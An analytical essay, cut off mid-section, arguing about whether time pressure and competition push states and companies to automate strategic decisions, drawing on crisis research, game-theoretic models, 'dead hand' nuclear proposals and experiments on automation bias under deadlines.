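# Time Pressure and Human Oversight in Strategic Decisions

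## The argument and its terms

Governments and companies use software to watch for threats, sort information and recommend actions. People usually make the final decision, and much of the debate about these systems concerns how much control this gives them when they have little time to decide. For example, an officer at an air defence post might have four minutes to accept or reject a machine's assessment that an approaching aircraft is about to attack. The officer has the authority to reject the assessment, but four minutes may not be long enough to find a reason to do so.

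A strategic decision is a choice by a state or an organisation whose effects are large, hard to reverse and likely to provoke a response from a rival. Shooting down the aircraft of a nuclear-armed neighbour would qualify. For a company, releasing a powerful AI model a month ahead of a competitor might qualify too. The case for slowing such decisions down has five premises:

1. Rivals gain by acting faster than one another.
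2. This leads them to automate parts of their decisions.
3. The people who remain in the process check less well when they are in a hurry.
4. Errors in strategic decisions can be catastrophic.
5. States and companies can slow their decisions at a tolerable cost, and doing so restores the checking.

If all five hold, states and companies should set time aside for people to check what machines propose. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, come close to making the whole argument. They describe armed forces that speed up for fear of falling behind, and they want designers to slow a system down where a person must make a high-stakes judgement.

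A reader can accept some of the premises and reject others. A state might agree that speed is an advantage and still not automate. For instance, it could make its forces so hard to destroy that it doesn't need to hurry. Premise 3 assumes that people check a machine's advice better when they have more time. If they approve it as readily in an hour as in a minute, the extra time doesn't help. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a paper on AI in emergency medical services, cites studies in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to look at a case beforehand, and followed them less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. These findings give some support to premises 3 and 5, though they may not apply to heads of state.

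On its own, premise 4 is a reason to want accurate decisions, which may or may not be slow, because a government that waits too long to confirm a real attack also makes a catastrophic error. Premise 5 seems the most open to challenge. It combines a claim about the harm delay does with a claim about psychology, and premise 1 weighs against the first claim, because the more a rival gains by speed, the more harm a delay does.

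### Measuring time pressure

Decision time is the interval between the moment a decision-maker learns of a problem and the last moment at which a decision can still take effect. Time pressure is the amount by which that interval falls short of what the decision needs. As a fraction:

time pressure = (time required − time available) / time required

Suppose the officer has four minutes to check the warning but needs twelve to do it properly, by calling a second radar station and asking civilian controllers about the flight. The time pressure is (12 − 4) / 12, or about 0.67. It would be zero if the two times matched, and it approaches one as the available time shrinks to zero. A negative value means there is time to spare. Dividing by the time required matters because an eight-minute shortfall can be more serious in some cases than in others. A staff that needs sixty minutes and has fifty-two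 is also eight minutes short, but its time pressure is only 0.13.

Ordóñez, Benson and Pittarello (2015), in *Time-pressure perception and decision making*, compared this measure with a simple difference and a simple ratio. Participants read how long a task would take and how long they would have, then rated how much pressure they would feel. The fraction above fitted their ratings best, which is decent evidence that it describes felt pressure. Ratings of an imagined task are much weaker evidence of how many mistakes people would make in a real one.

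*Combining Time and Intensity Effects in Assessing Operator Information Processing Load*, a study of simulated air traffic control, uses a different measure. Its model divides the time a controller needs by the time allowed, and treats the resulting ratio as determining both reported workload and performance. The officer's ratio would be 3. The ratio always ranks situations in the same order as the earlier fraction, because the fraction equals one minus the inverse of the ratio. Researchers on software projects also use the fraction. *Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reports a version that subtracts the time the customer agreed to from the estimated length of a project, then divides by the estimate.

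The formula gives two ways to reduce the officer's time pressure. Four more minutes would lower it to (12 − 8) / 12, or 0.33. A tool that halved the work of checking would lower it by the same amount, to (6 − 4) / 6, provided that checking the tool did not use up the minutes it saved.

The time required for a check depends on how good the check has to be, so the measure means little until someone sets that standard. An officer who thinks a glance at the screen is enough needs ten seconds and, with four minutes available, is under no time pressure. An organisation can therefore eliminate time pressure on paper by lowering its standard of checking.

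### Deadlines, urgency and crises

A deadline is a time limit set by events or rules, while urgency is a feeling, and people can have either without the other. A shop that advertises "only one left" creates urgency without a deadline. In a paper on deception in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), Peta Masters and colleagues list urgency among the means manipulators use to provoke an unreflective response. They add that the effect depends on the perception of having too little time, which may not match the time available. This applies as much to rivals who want to rush a government into a decision as to salesmen.

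In foreign policy research, the political scientist Charles Hermann drew the same distinction in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable* (1969). He held that time can be measured by the clock but that leaders act on the time they think they have. He defined an international crisis as a situation that threatens decision-makers' high-priority goals, restricts the time available for a response, and takes them by surprise. American leaders first met about the invasion of South Korea on the evening of Sunday 25 June 1950, and President Truman committed ground troops early on Friday 30 June. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a week passed between the first presidential meeting, on 16 October, and the proclamation of the blockade. The deadline was when the Soviet missiles would become operational, because removing them after that would risk a launch. Cuba allowed somewhat more time than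 Korea by the calendar, and Hermann cites some evidence that the difference felt even larger to the participants.

Hermann hypothesized that crises push decisions up to the highest officials, who skip normal procedures, rely on incomplete analogies with the past, and tend to do too much or too little. Hermann compared crises with situations that lack one of the three elements. With high threat and surprise but plenty of time, a government can search for new ideas. Hermann's example is the fifteen weeks in 1947 that began with Britain's withdrawal of aid from Greece and led to the Marshall Plan. With high threat and little time but no surprise, a government tends to carry out a plan it already has. For example, General Clay had suggested an airlift to Berlin by early April 1948, and when Soviet forces began to stop traffic on 24 June, Clay called for one to start the next day.

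The Berlin case matters for premise 5 because it shows that a government can do some of its thinking before the time pressure begins. Hermann also saw that once the event occurs, leaders have no time to consider major alternatives, and those who have already studied the problem may respond almost by reflex. Pre-delegation, in which leaders give subordinates authority in advance to act if set conditions arise, has the same strength and weakness.

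### Imposed and created scarcity

Time pressure can come from events or from policy. Amoroso and colleagues call the first kind inherent and the second induced. Plainer words are "imposed" and "created." A ballistic missile attack imposes time pressure because the missile typically takes less than thirty minutes to reach its target, and changing procedures can't lengthen the flight.

The paper's example of created scarcity is the Israeli military's reported use of decision support systems in Gaza. A decision support system is software that sorts information or recommends actions while a person keeps formal authority. According to investigations by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which relied on anonymous sources, automation raised the targeting division's output from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Sources said superiors judged staff by the number of targets they produced. One source, speaking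 of a system named Lavender, reported spending about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. If these accounts are accurate, the hurry came largely from the chain of command. If a proper legal review of one target would have taken ten minutes (600 seconds), the time pressure would have been (600 − 20) / 600, or 0.97.

Created scarcity need not be deliberate. Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers on software projects and found that time pressure in those projects usually starts with a bad estimate of how long the work will take. A company makes a similar mistake when it announces a release date before it knows how long safety testing will take, and it can undo the mistake by moving the date.

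The two kinds of deadline are not always distinct. Physics fixes a missile's flight time, but that time sets a deadline for retaliation only if a state intends to fire before the warheads land. Competition also blurs the distinction. If two rivals each speed up because the other has, each experiences the deadline as imposed by the other, although they created it together. Neither can remove it as easily as a commander can scrap a quota.

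### What oversight needs besides time

Human oversight, in the sense that matters for premises 3 and 5, is a person's real ability to understand, question, change or stop what a system proposes or does. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, break this ability into four conditions:

- *Causal power*: some action open to the person would avert the harm.
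- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the system, the situation and the effects of stepping in to tell when to act and how.
- *Self-control*: the person can choose an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or boredom may prevent.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk.

Competence is not on the list because, as Sterz and colleagues see it, competence works through the other conditions: a trained officer knows what a false radar track looks like and what to do about it. Time works through them too. A few seconds may be too short to learn anything, and if the option to override lasts only a split second, the overseer loses causal power as well. Fast oversight can still be effective, as in their example of a worker who sees a factory robot about to injure someone and hits the stop button by reflex. Under the formula above, there is no shortfall in this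 case because recognising the danger takes almost no time. Judging whether a radar track is an airliner or a bomber takes longer.

Authority to refuse is the condition that organisations most easily fake. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that ignores objections by default. Even a real power to refuse can lose its force if using it brings extra work or blame, and more time to decide would not help much with either. An overseer who must file a report after every override may let a bad recommendation through, and one who expects personal blame for a wrong refusal, but can blame the machine for a wrong approval, has a reason to approve.

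Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the agency to prevent harm. *Don't blame me* (2026) provides some experimental evidence of how people feel in that position. After a drone they were overseeing crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. People who feel that way might well stop looking hard for errors too, but this evidence doesn't show that they do.

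Oversight also requires accepting the machine's output when it is right. The most demanding standard in Gaube and colleagues is that the person should catch the machine's wrong outputs and trust its right ones, so that the two together do better than either alone. An officer who rejected every warning would never shoot down an airliner, but would also fail to respond to a real attack.

### In, on and out of the loop

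Military writers often describe a person's role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. A person is *in the loop* if the system cannot act until the person approves. A person is *on the loop* if the system acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. People are *out of the loop* if nobody can intervene when the system acts, as in an automated response, which a system carries out as soon as set conditions arise.

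These terms are not always used in the same way. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes F/A-18 pilots who keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells them to stay "out of the loop" but to monitor the launch closely, which is nearer to "on the loop" as defined above. Kahn uses the case to argue that putting a human in front of a machine does not in itself improve safety and can reduce it. That seems right for catapult launches, but a launch is a narrow, repeatable task on which engineers can test the computer against pilots, and nobody has a comparable record for decisions about whether a war has begun.

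The three terms describe where a person sits in a process, which is a poor guide to how much oversight the person exercises. The reviewers in the Gaza reports were in the loop for every target they approved. They could formally refuse, but according to the sources they had too little time to find grounds for refusing, and their superiors counted approvals. They would also have been prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of an alert, without adequate checking. A commander who spends a month deciding when an air defence system may fire by itself is out of the loop when it fires, and so cannot notice that a particular aircraft is an airliner. But the commander may still have exercised more judgement over the outcome than someone who approves each shot in twenty seconds.

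## Why competition for speed leads to automation

Much of the military case for deciding quickly goes back to John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who retired from the Air Force in 1975 and then spent years briefing officers on how wars are won and lost. In *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd divided what each side does into a cycle of observation, orientation, decision and action, which officers now call the OODA loop. Each side observes by gathering information and orients by interpreting it through its experience, training and culture. It then chooses a course of action and carries it out, which changes the situation and starts the cycle again.

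Boyd advised going through the cycle faster than the enemy. If one side moves again before the other has understood its last move, the other is responding to a situation that no longer exists. Boyd expected an enemy in that position to become confused and overreact or underreact. Examples in the slides include the German attack on France in 1940 and the combat between American F-86 and Soviet-built MiG-15 fighters over Korea.

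An article from INFORMS (2010), a society of operations researchers, calls it an oversimplification to say, as people often do, that the shorter loop always wins. Boyd gave great weight to orientation, and also wanted commanders to know when to slow down. A side that misreads the situation and acts within seconds only makes its mistake sooner. The loop has still been influential, and according to Price (2023) it underlies the Pentagon's plans for joint command and control across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

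### The slowest step

Suppose an air defence unit takes 60 seconds to detect and track an aircraft, 120 to identify it, 60 for an officer to decide whether to fire, and 60 to fire. The officer's decision takes up 20% of the 300-second cycle. The unit then buys software and faster launchers that cut the other three steps to 10 seconds in total. The cycle now lasts 70 seconds, and the officer's decision takes up 86% of it. Halving the decision time would now shorten the cycle by 43%, compared with 10% before.

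The gain from hurrying or removing the officer has grown, even though the officer is no slower than before. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that software can cut the time spent observing and orienting to almost zero, so the person at the decision step limits the speed of the whole cycle. A rival who removes that person completes the cycle in about 10 seconds, compared with the unit's 70.

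The best evidence in the piece comes from computer security. According to the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first observed attack on it fell to a year around 2021, to a month in 2025, and to a week and then a day in 2026. AI tools can now write a repair as well as find the flaw, but if the repair waits overnight for someone's approval, attackers may be inside the network by morning. This supports premise 1 well for network defence but less well for missiles, because engineers can usually undo a bad repair, unlike a missile strike.

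Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, calls for commands that exercise human authority "at machine speed." People cannot literally act that fast, so in practice they would set aims and limits in advance, let machines act within them, and become more involved in individual decisions when the risk of escalation rises. Annett still sees a use for a person in the loop when a decision commits a state to a course of action. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on military robots, describes the same tension between speed and control, and draws on the relationship between a commander and a subordinate to try to resolve it.

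### A two-player game

A faster decision cycle is worth having only if it leaves a state better off after its rival responds. A simple game shows when it does. Two states each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to respond to threats either at human pace, with a person approving each response, or at machine pace, with automated responses. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

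| | Rival is human-paced | Rival is machine-paced |
|---|---|---|
| **State is human-paced** | 3 | 0 |
| **State is machine-paced** | 4 or 2 | 1 |

The numbers are illustrative. Two human-paced states get 3 each because people have a chance to catch false alarms. Two machine-paced states get 1 each because neither has an edge and both risk a fight that nobody can stop. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, asked on the 80,000 Hours podcast how anyone would end a war that moves at superhuman speed, and had no good answer.

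If a state that automates alone gets 4, automating is the better choice whatever the rival does. It yields 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival automates. Both states therefore automate and get 1 each, although each would have preferred the 3 they could have had if both had held back. Trust doesn't solve this prisoner's dilemma, because a state that was certain of its rival's restraint would automate to take advantage of it.

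The result changes if the lone automator gets only 2, perhaps because responding faster brings little advantage and might lead to shooting down an airliner. Let *p* be the probability that the rival stays human-paced. The average payoff is then 3*p* for staying human-paced and 2*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, for automating. The first is larger when *p* is above one half, so a state should stay human-paced if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, and automate if it thinks the probability is below 50%.

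In this case, fear of what the other will do can by itself lead both states to automate. Suppose neither state wants to automate, but each thinks there is a 30% chance that the other sees speed as decisive and will automate regardless. Each then sees a 70% chance that its rival shares its preferences, but gives such a rival only a 70% chance of holding back, because that rival has doubts of its own. The overall probability that the rival holds back is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. At that probability, automating now has an expected payoff of 1.49, compared with 1.47 for holding back. Both states therefore automate, and each takes the other's choice as proof that its fear was justified.

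The threshold depends on the payoffs. If the lone automator gets *x*, and *x* is less than 3, holding back is better when *p* exceeds 1/(4 − *x*). When *x* is 2.5, a state needs to be 67% confident that its rival will hold back, and as *x* approaches 3 it needs to be almost certain. Being slower also matters less to some states than to others. If *x* is 2 and a state would get 0.8 instead of 0 when only its rival automates, because its forces would survive a fast attack, it could hold back with only 17% confidence in the rival.

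Much of the public argument for military automation is about *p*. Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for the podcast, says Scharre thinks armed forces don't necessarily want to take people out of the loop but face competitive pressure to do so. Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity," a point at which combat moves too fast for human decisions, and an article from CNAS (2018), a Washington think tank, presented the idea to American readers as a warning. An article in The Cipher Brief claims that America's adversaries are moving towards machine speed faster than America is. A Chinese officer who read that claim would have a reason to think the United States is moving faster than China. Statements like these are weak evidence of what either side has built, but in the second version of the game they can change what both sides do.

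The game leaves out a lot, including repeated rounds, inspections and the chance to reverse a decision. In practice, a state also has intermediate options, such as automating tracking but leaving firing to an officer. The same table, with different payoffs, could describe two AI companies deciding whether to shorten their safety tests.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

The case for automation is strongest when time is shortest. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, write that Soviet bombers would have needed hours to reach the United States, while a land-based missile needs about thirty minutes and a submarine-launched missile about fifteen. They quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might arrive six minutes after launch. They also fear that cruise missiles that are hard to detect by radar could destroy parts of the American command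 system before it could respond.

They conclude that the United States may need an AI system that would detect an attack, choose a response from those the president had already approved, and order it. They expect readers to think of *Dr. Strangelove*. They also argue that Russia and China don't face the moral dilemmas that trouble Americans. In the game, this amounts to claiming that *p* is low.

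Lowther and McGiffin discuss three alternatives. The United States could build forces that can absorb a first strike and still retaliate. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was coming. Or it could station missiles near its rivals, so that they faced the same shortage of time and had a reason to negotiate. They care less about which option Washington picks than about its neglect of the problem. They concede that AI might ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree," and that a system can't learn nuclear war by playing it over and over, the way a computer learns Go.

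*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) gives a more detailed and more persuasive version. After an election, the new president would go through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the option closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would carry out that option. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree on each assessment, and a person would be brought in if they disagreed.

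They compare this with present practice, in which a president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide, probably while moving to a bunker or an aircraft. Presidents don't take part in the regular exercises, so they would be doing this for the first time. By comparison, an unhurried discussion in peacetime looks like an improvement in human judgement.

But the peacetime discussion only settles what to do if an attack is real, not whether a particular warning is real. In automatic mode, nobody would check whether a warning was real unless the algorithms disagreed, and algorithms of different designs can make the same mistake if they all depend on the same faulty sensor. Manual mode keeps most of the benefit of the discussion without this danger. A president could get much of that benefit without new software by joining the exercises, which Lowther and McGiffin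 also suggest.

They are also too quick to dismiss relying on forces that can survive a first strike. They object that many Americans would die and that the leadership might be killed, but firing back doesn't stop a missile already in flight. Waiting to retaliate adds to the deaths only if it weakens deterrence or leaves the enemy with weapons to fire later. In *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) rejected the dead hand within a month of the first article, and no American government has publicly adopted it.

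### The Pentagon's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026, the American Secretary of War sent senior commanders an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026). Under the heading "Speed Wins," he described military AI as a race in which "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." The unclassified text doesn't define "imperfect alignment." AI researchers use "alignment" for how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend, so the Secretary seems to be telling commanders to tolerate some systems that don't quite do what people want.

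The Secretary's orders are meant to let the Pentagon deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and the Secretary wants to eliminate barriers including some in testing and certification. One of seven priority projects will develop AI agents for managing battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes.

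Most of this concerns how fast the Pentagon buys and fields AI, rather than how fast AI responds in battle. The case for buying faster is quite strong. Commercial models improve within months, and an army that takes years to approve one will fight with an obsolete version. Buying slowly also doesn't give an officer more time to think during an attack. The unclassified text contains no instruction for commanders to take people out of decisions to use force.

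How quickly the Pentagon fields a system affects how quickly an officer can use it well. An officer who has four minutes to judge a machine's warning needs to know when the machine tends to be wrong, and much of that knowledge comes from tests. If the Pentagon fields a system before anyone has found its weaknesses, the officer will need longer to check each output or will check it less well. The Secretary also ranks the two risks without estimating either. The ranking is plausible for software that schedules repairs, where a mistake causes a delay of a few days, but much less plausible for software that identifies incoming missiles.

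The Pentagon's measures may matter more than the slogan. Project leaders must report monthly how quickly they deploy systems and how quickly those systems complete a cycle. The Secretary also asks for measures of usage, mission effect and model objectivity, but not of how often people catch a system's errors. Annett, who agrees that speed will be decisive, recommends measuring the quality of decisions and whether commanders can control escalation. Without such measures, the monthly figures show only the delay when an officer stops to question a machine's output.

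### Automating to make a threat believable

States may also automate to make their nuclear threats more believable, which has little to do with speed. A nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite devastating retaliation. Strategists compare this to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window wins, provided the other driver can still swerve. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer does something similar, because fear of retaliation would not stop the computer from launching.

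Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in *Delegating Destruction* with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. In the story, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin keeps the final decision, and in the other Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect a NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the order is real.

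In the first experiment, 800 members of the public each read one version. Those who read about the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher, and they also thought an accidental launch was more likely, by over 13 points. Strong opposition to crossing Putin's red line rose from 10.9% to 20%. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, left out the sentence about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat was again more believable, but its effect on willingness to cross the red line was no longer statistically significant.

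In the third experiment, 117 Members of Parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. They were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, but they did not find that threat more believable. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that the MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use averaged 38.5% when Putin would decide and 39.1% when a computer would.

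This fits poorly with the theory, which predicts that people back down because they believe the threat more. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that voters would forgive them more easily for backing down. The experiment doesn't test either explanation. It also tells respondents that the system is switched on, whereas a real government would have to wonder whether Putin was bluffing. I take the results as moderate evidence that automated threats can frighten people into concessions, and as weak evidence that a leader would decide to make one.

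The coercive motive also changes the payoffs. Two machines that are each committed to firing could start a nuclear war, so suppose the payoff from mutual automation is −10 instead of 1, and the lone automator gets 4. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is now 4*p* − 10(1 − *p*) from automating and 3*p* from holding back, so automating is better only when *p* is above 10/11, or about 91%. A state with this motive automates because it expects its rival not to, whereas in the contest over speed it automates because it expects its rival to. It gains by going first and telling everyone. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) contrasts this offensive use with Perimeter, which the Soviet Union built to guarantee retaliation if an American strike killed its leaders.

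The two motives can appear in the same proposal. Lowther and McGiffin suggest that in a crisis the president could switch the American system to automatic and tell the adversary. Procedures that give leaders more time would do little to stop a leader from automating to make a threat believable, because that leader is trying to give up the chance to reconsider.

### What holds states back

Leaders tend to guard their authority, which is a real obstacle to automating decisions at the top of a government. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that many leaders would hate to lose personal control over nuclear weapons, and Lowther and McGiffin accept that a president might refuse even to choose responses in advance. But the same motive can also favor automation. James Johnson, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that an authoritarian ruler who fears a coup may automate nuclear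 forces so that fewer officers have any say over them. Lower down, a general who would never give up a decision may be glad to replace the judgement of fifty lieutenants with software that follows the general's settings.

Another objection is that fast tools don't necessarily make for fast conflicts. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) examines 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, including that it moves at network speed tactically and that it is slower at the operational and strategic levels. This difference makes sense because a program can break into a power company's network in seconds, but people still have to decide whether cutting off the power would serve their aims, how the other government would respond, and whether the access is more useful for gathering intelligence.

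That counts against the idea that competition must speed up every decision. Tactical decisions are still under pressure to be fast, though, and some of them have strategic effects. The air defence officer's decision is tactical by rank and procedure, but if the aircraft belongs to a nuclear-armed neighbour, the government will begin its slower deliberations only after the missile has hit.

Nuclear weapons provide the strongest evidence against a sweeping version of premise 2. No public evidence shows that any nuclear-armed state has given AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Johnson describes a general agreement among these states not to hand such decisions to machines. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to human control, while Russia has not. Secrecy makes it hard to be certain, but decades of rivalry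 under a thirty-minute deadline do not seem to have pushed any state to automate the launch decision. In the game's terms, states may doubt that automating only the launch decision would gain them much, or they may fear mutual automation far more than a payoff of 1 implies.

However, Premise 2 is only that rivals automate parts of their decisions, and a promise to keep human control over launch does not rule that out. A state can keep the promise and still let software detect an attack, judge how likely it is to be real and draw up the options. A president with six minutes to choose would have full authority to reject those options but almost no independent way to tell whether they were wrong.

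## What time pressure does to judgement and to checking a machine

A president with six minutes to respond to a machine's warning has to judge whether the warning is right and decide what to do about it. Premise 3 concerns the first task. Much of the research on time pressure is about judgement without a machine, but it helps explain how checking can fail.

### Judgement without a machine

Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1988), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, asked people to choose between gambles. A computer screen hid the odds and payoffs behind boxes that participants opened one at a time, so the researchers could see what each person looked at and in what order. Under moderate time pressure, people mostly sped up and skipped some of the less important information. Under severe pressure, they also changed their method, tending to compare all the gambles on one feature,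 such as the payoff of the most likely outcome, instead of working out what each gamble was worth.

Switching to a simpler rule can be sensible. In the researchers' computer simulations, a simple rule that finished in time often did better than a thorough one that ran out of time halfway. An officer with four minutes might therefore do better to check one telling fact, such as whether the aircraft is on a civilian flight path, than to start a twelve-minute procedure and abandon it. But that fact may be misleading, and a hurried officer won't check the others that would show this.

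*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) measured what hurried people skip. Its 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, uncovering a small part of each image at a time. A group with ten seconds per bag got 90.4% right, and a group with five seconds got 83.7%. Missed weapons accounted for most of the difference. When a bag contained a weapon, the two groups searched about the same amount of the image, but when it didn't, the hurried group gave up sooner.

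A short deadline mainly makes it harder to establish that there is no weapon, because that requires looking everywhere, while a search can stop once a weapon is found. Someone who has to rule out an attack faces the same difficulty. The hurried screeners leaned towards "no threat", perhaps partly because the experiment counted a missed deadline as that answer. In an air defence post, where failing to respond could be fatal, time pressure might instead push people towards judging that there is a threat.

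Time pressure doesn't always make people perform worse. Kuutila and colleagues cite research in which professional accountants did better under time pressure while students did worse. They also found that most of the high-quality studies of software projects report higher productivity and lower quality under time pressure. That trade-off can suit a company that ships hundreds of small features. A government deciding whether it is under attack makes one decision, so it would lose quality without gaining output.

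### Leaders and companies

To study how pressure affects decisions about war, the political scientist Ole Holsti coded messages that European leaders wrote in the weeks before the First World War (*The 1914 Case*, 1965). As the crisis deepened, the leaders wrote more about the shortage of time. They also tended to describe their own side as having no choice and the other side as free to step back. If both sides believe this, each waits for the other to give way.

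These findings fit Hermann's hypotheses about crises, but leaders have other reasons to write that they have no choice, such as wanting to blame an enemy. The messages also can't be used to separate the effect of hurry from that of fear, because both grew in the same weeks.

Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002), in *The Speed Trap*, describe a 19-month study of an internet start-up whose managers thought they had to decide fast to survive. Fast decisions served them well at first, but created commitments that seemed to call for still more speed, and the quality of the decisions fell. The study shows how an organisation can create its own time pressure by deciding fast. Because it covers only one company, it can't establish that a slower one would have survived.

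Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, reported more encouraging results from a study of eight microcomputer companies. The executives who decided fastest used more information and considered more alternatives than the slow ones, and their companies performed better. These executives followed current figures closely, compared several options at once and drew on experienced advisers.

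However, "fast" in that study meant taking up to about four months, while the slowest companies took a year or more. The fast executives already knew their business in detail, so they needed less time to decide. In terms of the earlier formula, they reduced the time required instead of accepting a shortfall. Success may also have made some executives decisive, rather than the other way round. The study is good evidence that slow decisions aren't necessarily careful, which matters for premise 5, but it is weak evidence about a team that needs a month and gets a day.

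### When to trust a quick judgement

The psychologist Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who often have to decide within seconds and rarely compare options. They recognise a fire as one of a familiar kind, think of a response that usually works, and imagine how it would play out. Daniel Kahneman, by contrast, spent much of his career documenting the errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein asked when people should trust an expert's quick judgement, and they largely agreed. The environment has to be regular enough for cues to predict outcomes, and the expert needs long practice with prompt and clear feedback. The expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the judgement is sound.

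Parts of the air defence officer's job meet these conditions. The officer sees many ordinary flights and can soon find out which were airliners. But the officer may never have seen an attack, and so may have had no chance to learn what one looks like on the screen. A president deciding about nuclear war has even less experience to draw on.

Feedback in a crisis is also hard to interpret. If a government stands firm and its rival backs down, officials can't tell whether firmness worked or the rival never meant to attack. Exercises provide practice, but they teach people the patterns the exercise designers expect.

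Learning to judge a machine takes the same kind of practice. To sense that a warning is false, people need to have seen many false warnings and learned afterwards that they were false. A more reliable machine gives them fewer chances to do this. If a warning system produces one serious false alarm every ten years, most officers will finish a three-year posting without seeing one.

### Checking a machine

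In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and asked whether both faces belonged to the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants gave an answer, saw a simulated face recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. The researchers told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

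The advice raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, and it helped more when people had looked for two seconds than for ten. People changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after two seconds and in 14.8% after ten. Hua and colleagues fairly describe this as greater reliance on the machine, but it doesn't necessarily mean that people checked less carefully.

The published averages imply that unaided accuracy was about 63% after two seconds and 68% after ten, so hurried people had more mistakes to correct. If the machine's errors were unrelated to the participants', participants would have disagreed with the machine in roughly 39% of trials after two seconds and 35% after ten. On that assumption, they deferred to the machine in about 45% of disagreements when hurried and 42% when not, a small difference.

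The trials in which the system was wrong matter more for oversight. After people saw the wrong answer, their accuracy on these trials fell by 44% in the two-second condition and by 31% in the ten-second condition. The difference is in the direction premise 3 predicts, but it wasn't statistically significant. The system made only two errors in each condition, so each person had very few chances to catch one. The results of an earlier experiment with an easier set of faces were also in the predicted direction but not significant.

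People's doubt about their own answers seems to have strongly affected whether they switched to the system's. When the system was wrong, they switched in 33% of the trials where they had first said they were guessing and 6.7% of those where they had been definite. The rates were almost the same when the system was right, at 30% and 6.7%. Participants had little else to go on, because the faces had gone and the system gave no reasons. More time to look at the faces improved their first answers, but no condition let them go back and check the system's answer.

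In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In each round, they faced a ten-second countdown for half the images. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often an expert who had first been on the correct side of a 25% threshold, which matters for genetic testing, then followed a wrong AI estimate across it. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, or about 7% each time.

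In those cases, the experts' final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without. The researchers take this as a sign that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, even if not more common. They may be right, but individual errors varied widely (standard deviations of 21 and 17 points), so a gap of about 8 points between two groups of 19 cases could easily arise by chance.

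The evidence that hurry increased reliance is better. The researchers measured how far each expert moved between the two rounds, relative to the AI's figure:

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − AI| + |final − first|)

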